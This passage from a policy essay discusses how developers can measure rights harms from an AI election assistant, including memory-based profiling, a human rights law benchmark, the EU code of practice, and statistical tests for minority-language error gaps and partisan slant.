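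A single assessment is not enough, mainly because agents have memory. Yang cites research in which language models inferred people's location, income and sex from Reddit profiles with up to 85 per cent accuracy. An agent can combine such inferences over many conversations into a profile that didn't exist when the developer tested the agent. New tools and uses also change its behaviour. ECNL therefore wants due diligence to continue throughout a system's life, and Wisniak would start with specific uses, such as policing and immigration enforcement, where the people affected are least able to challenge them.

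The argument is convincing, but the 85 per cent figure measures what models can infer, not how often agents use such inferences against anyone. A developer could investigate this by testing the assistant with invented user histories. Testers would ask the same question about the political parties from two accounts, one that had mentioned a trade union meeting and one that had mentioned a business lunch, then compare the descriptions. They would also compare the agent's record of its actions with what the user had asked it to do. They would repeat the tests whenever the developer added a tool or changed how memory worked, because the earlier results would no longer apply.

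### Knowing the law is not the same as respecting it

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) introduced HumRightsBench, a pilot benchmark that tests whether a model can reason about human rights law, not whether its behaviour harms people's rights. The benchmark uses realistic scenarios about the right to water, which were checked by human rights professionals. The model has to recognise which obligation is at stake, recall the relevant rule, apply it and propose a remedy. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, and on the questions with fixed answers the models did worst at detecting violations.

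These scores matter if somebody wants a model to give legal advice or draft an impact assessment. A company that asks a model to list the rights its product might violate should worry that models are weak at spotting violations. But the scores don't measure how the model treats people, which can be better or worse than its legal knowledge suggests. For example, an assistant could explain discrimination law perfectly and still make three times as many mistakes in a minority language. Thais and colleagues are clear that they chose to test legal reasoning, so the main danger is that a developer will present a good score as evidence that its product respects rights.

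### What the EU code of practice asks for

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models must consider fundamental rights but do not always have to measure them. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised an earlier draft for moving discrimination and privacy to an optional list, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* noted that freedom of expression was on it too.

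The final text is somewhat stronger. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to list possible risks of five types, including risks to fundamental rights. Its examples include discrimination, freedom of information and democratic processes, which would cover harms B and C. The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that only the code's four named risks, from weapons to harmful manipulation, automatically count as systemic. A company could therefore consider harm C, decide that it isn't specific to the most advanced models, and assess it no further.

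If the company does treat a rights harm as systemic, the code's standards for measuring it are quite good. Tests should have large enough samples, and the company should keep monitoring the model after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, regular discussions with affected people and privacy-preserving log analysis. For the four main risks, the company has to define measurable levels of risk. For other risks, it may use different criteria if such levels aren't suitable, so a limit on the difference in error rates between languages could qualify.

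If a company's model leads to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, the code also requires the company to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. A voter's complaint might alert the company to harm A. The company may not learn of harm C until somebody compares the languages, so if it never makes the comparison, it may have nothing to report.

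The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced developers must address, which makes the requirement sound firmer than it is in the code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office could use such requests to ask developers which rights risks they considered and why they dropped any.

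### A measurement for harm C

The election assistant's developer could measure harm C with a fairly ordinary experiment in which testers ask the same questions in both languages and check the answers against the election authority's published rules. Native speakers write half of the questions in the minority language first, so that the test doesn't rely entirely on translations. A community organisation helps recruit these writers, including some people who gave up on the assistant.

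The number of questions depends on how small a difference the developer wants to find. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, each language needs about this many questions:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 1.28 gives a 90 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. With an error rate of 2 per cent in the majority language:

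| Error rate in the minority language | Questions needed in each language |
|---|---|
| 6% | About 500 |
| 4% | About 1,500 |
| 3% | About 5,100 |

A sample of 1,500 different questions seems a reasonable compromise. Asking 50 questions 30 times each would mostly reveal the same mistakes again.

The developer also needs a limit, agreed with the community organisation before anyone sees the results. Two percentage points is one possibility. If speakers of the minority language ask 50,000 questions, that limit would tolerate up to 1,000 extra wrong answers, and putting it that way may persuade everyone to choose a lower one. The trigger could then work as follows, using the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the error rates:

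- If the whole interval is above two points, the developer holds back the update until it has fixed the problem.
- If the whole interval is below two points, the developer releases the update and publishes both error rates.
- If the interval includes two points, the developer tests more questions before deciding.

With error rates of 6 and 2 per cent, the interval for the difference would typically run from 2.6 to 5.4 points, and the test would hold back the update about four times in five. Most other results would lead to more testing. If the faulty version is already in use, switching off the minority language would deprive people of information, so the developer should first try linking every answer about voting to the authority's page in that language.

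The developer should report errors that could make someone lose their vote separately from other errors, and set a stricter limit for them, because one wrong deadline is worse than several wrong dates for a televised debate.

### A measurement for harm B

For harm B, the comparison is between parties. Raman and colleagues compared a headline with its source, and a tester can go a step further by keeping the source the same and changing only the party's name. The tester writes an invented policy or an invented spending scandal, attributes it first to one party and then to the other, and asks the assistant to describe it. Software removes the names, and raters who don't know which party was involved score each description from −3 (very critical) to +3 (very favourable). The slant is the average difference:

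Slant = average of (score with party X's name − score with party Y's name)

Because the facts are identical, nobody can defend a difference by arguing that one party has had more scandals. The average also keeps the sign of each slant, so opposite slants cancel out.

Suppose the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about one point, and the assistant favours party X by only 0.1 points on average. No reader could notice that in a single answer. A developer would need about 1,050 pairs to detect it 90 per cent of the time ((1.96 + 1.28)² × (1 ÷ 0.1)²), and could collect them in a few days.

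If the 95 per cent interval for the slant excludes zero, the developer repeats the test with 1,050 new pairs. If the second test finds a slant in the same direction, the developer holds back the update and looks for the cause. An assistant with no slant would fail both tests about once in 800 attempts, and one with a slant of 0.1 would fail both about four times in five.

Swapping names can't detect every slant. When a voter asks an open question about a party, the assistant might mention flattering facts if it is one party and embarrassing facts if it is the other. To test this, the developer could take several hundred of the assistant's descriptions of the parties from real conversations, remove users' details, and have supporters of each party rate them. If both groups think the answers lean towards the same party, the developer should correct the answers. If each group thinks the answers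 favour the other side, the developer should publish both sets of ratings and explain its choices.

The developer should run both measurements before every update and weekly during the last month of registration. If the assistant has a memory, the tests should use invented user histories. After any correction, the developer should retest with new questions and publish the results from before and after. A minority-language speaker or a candidate who has never used the assistant could then check whether the correction worked.
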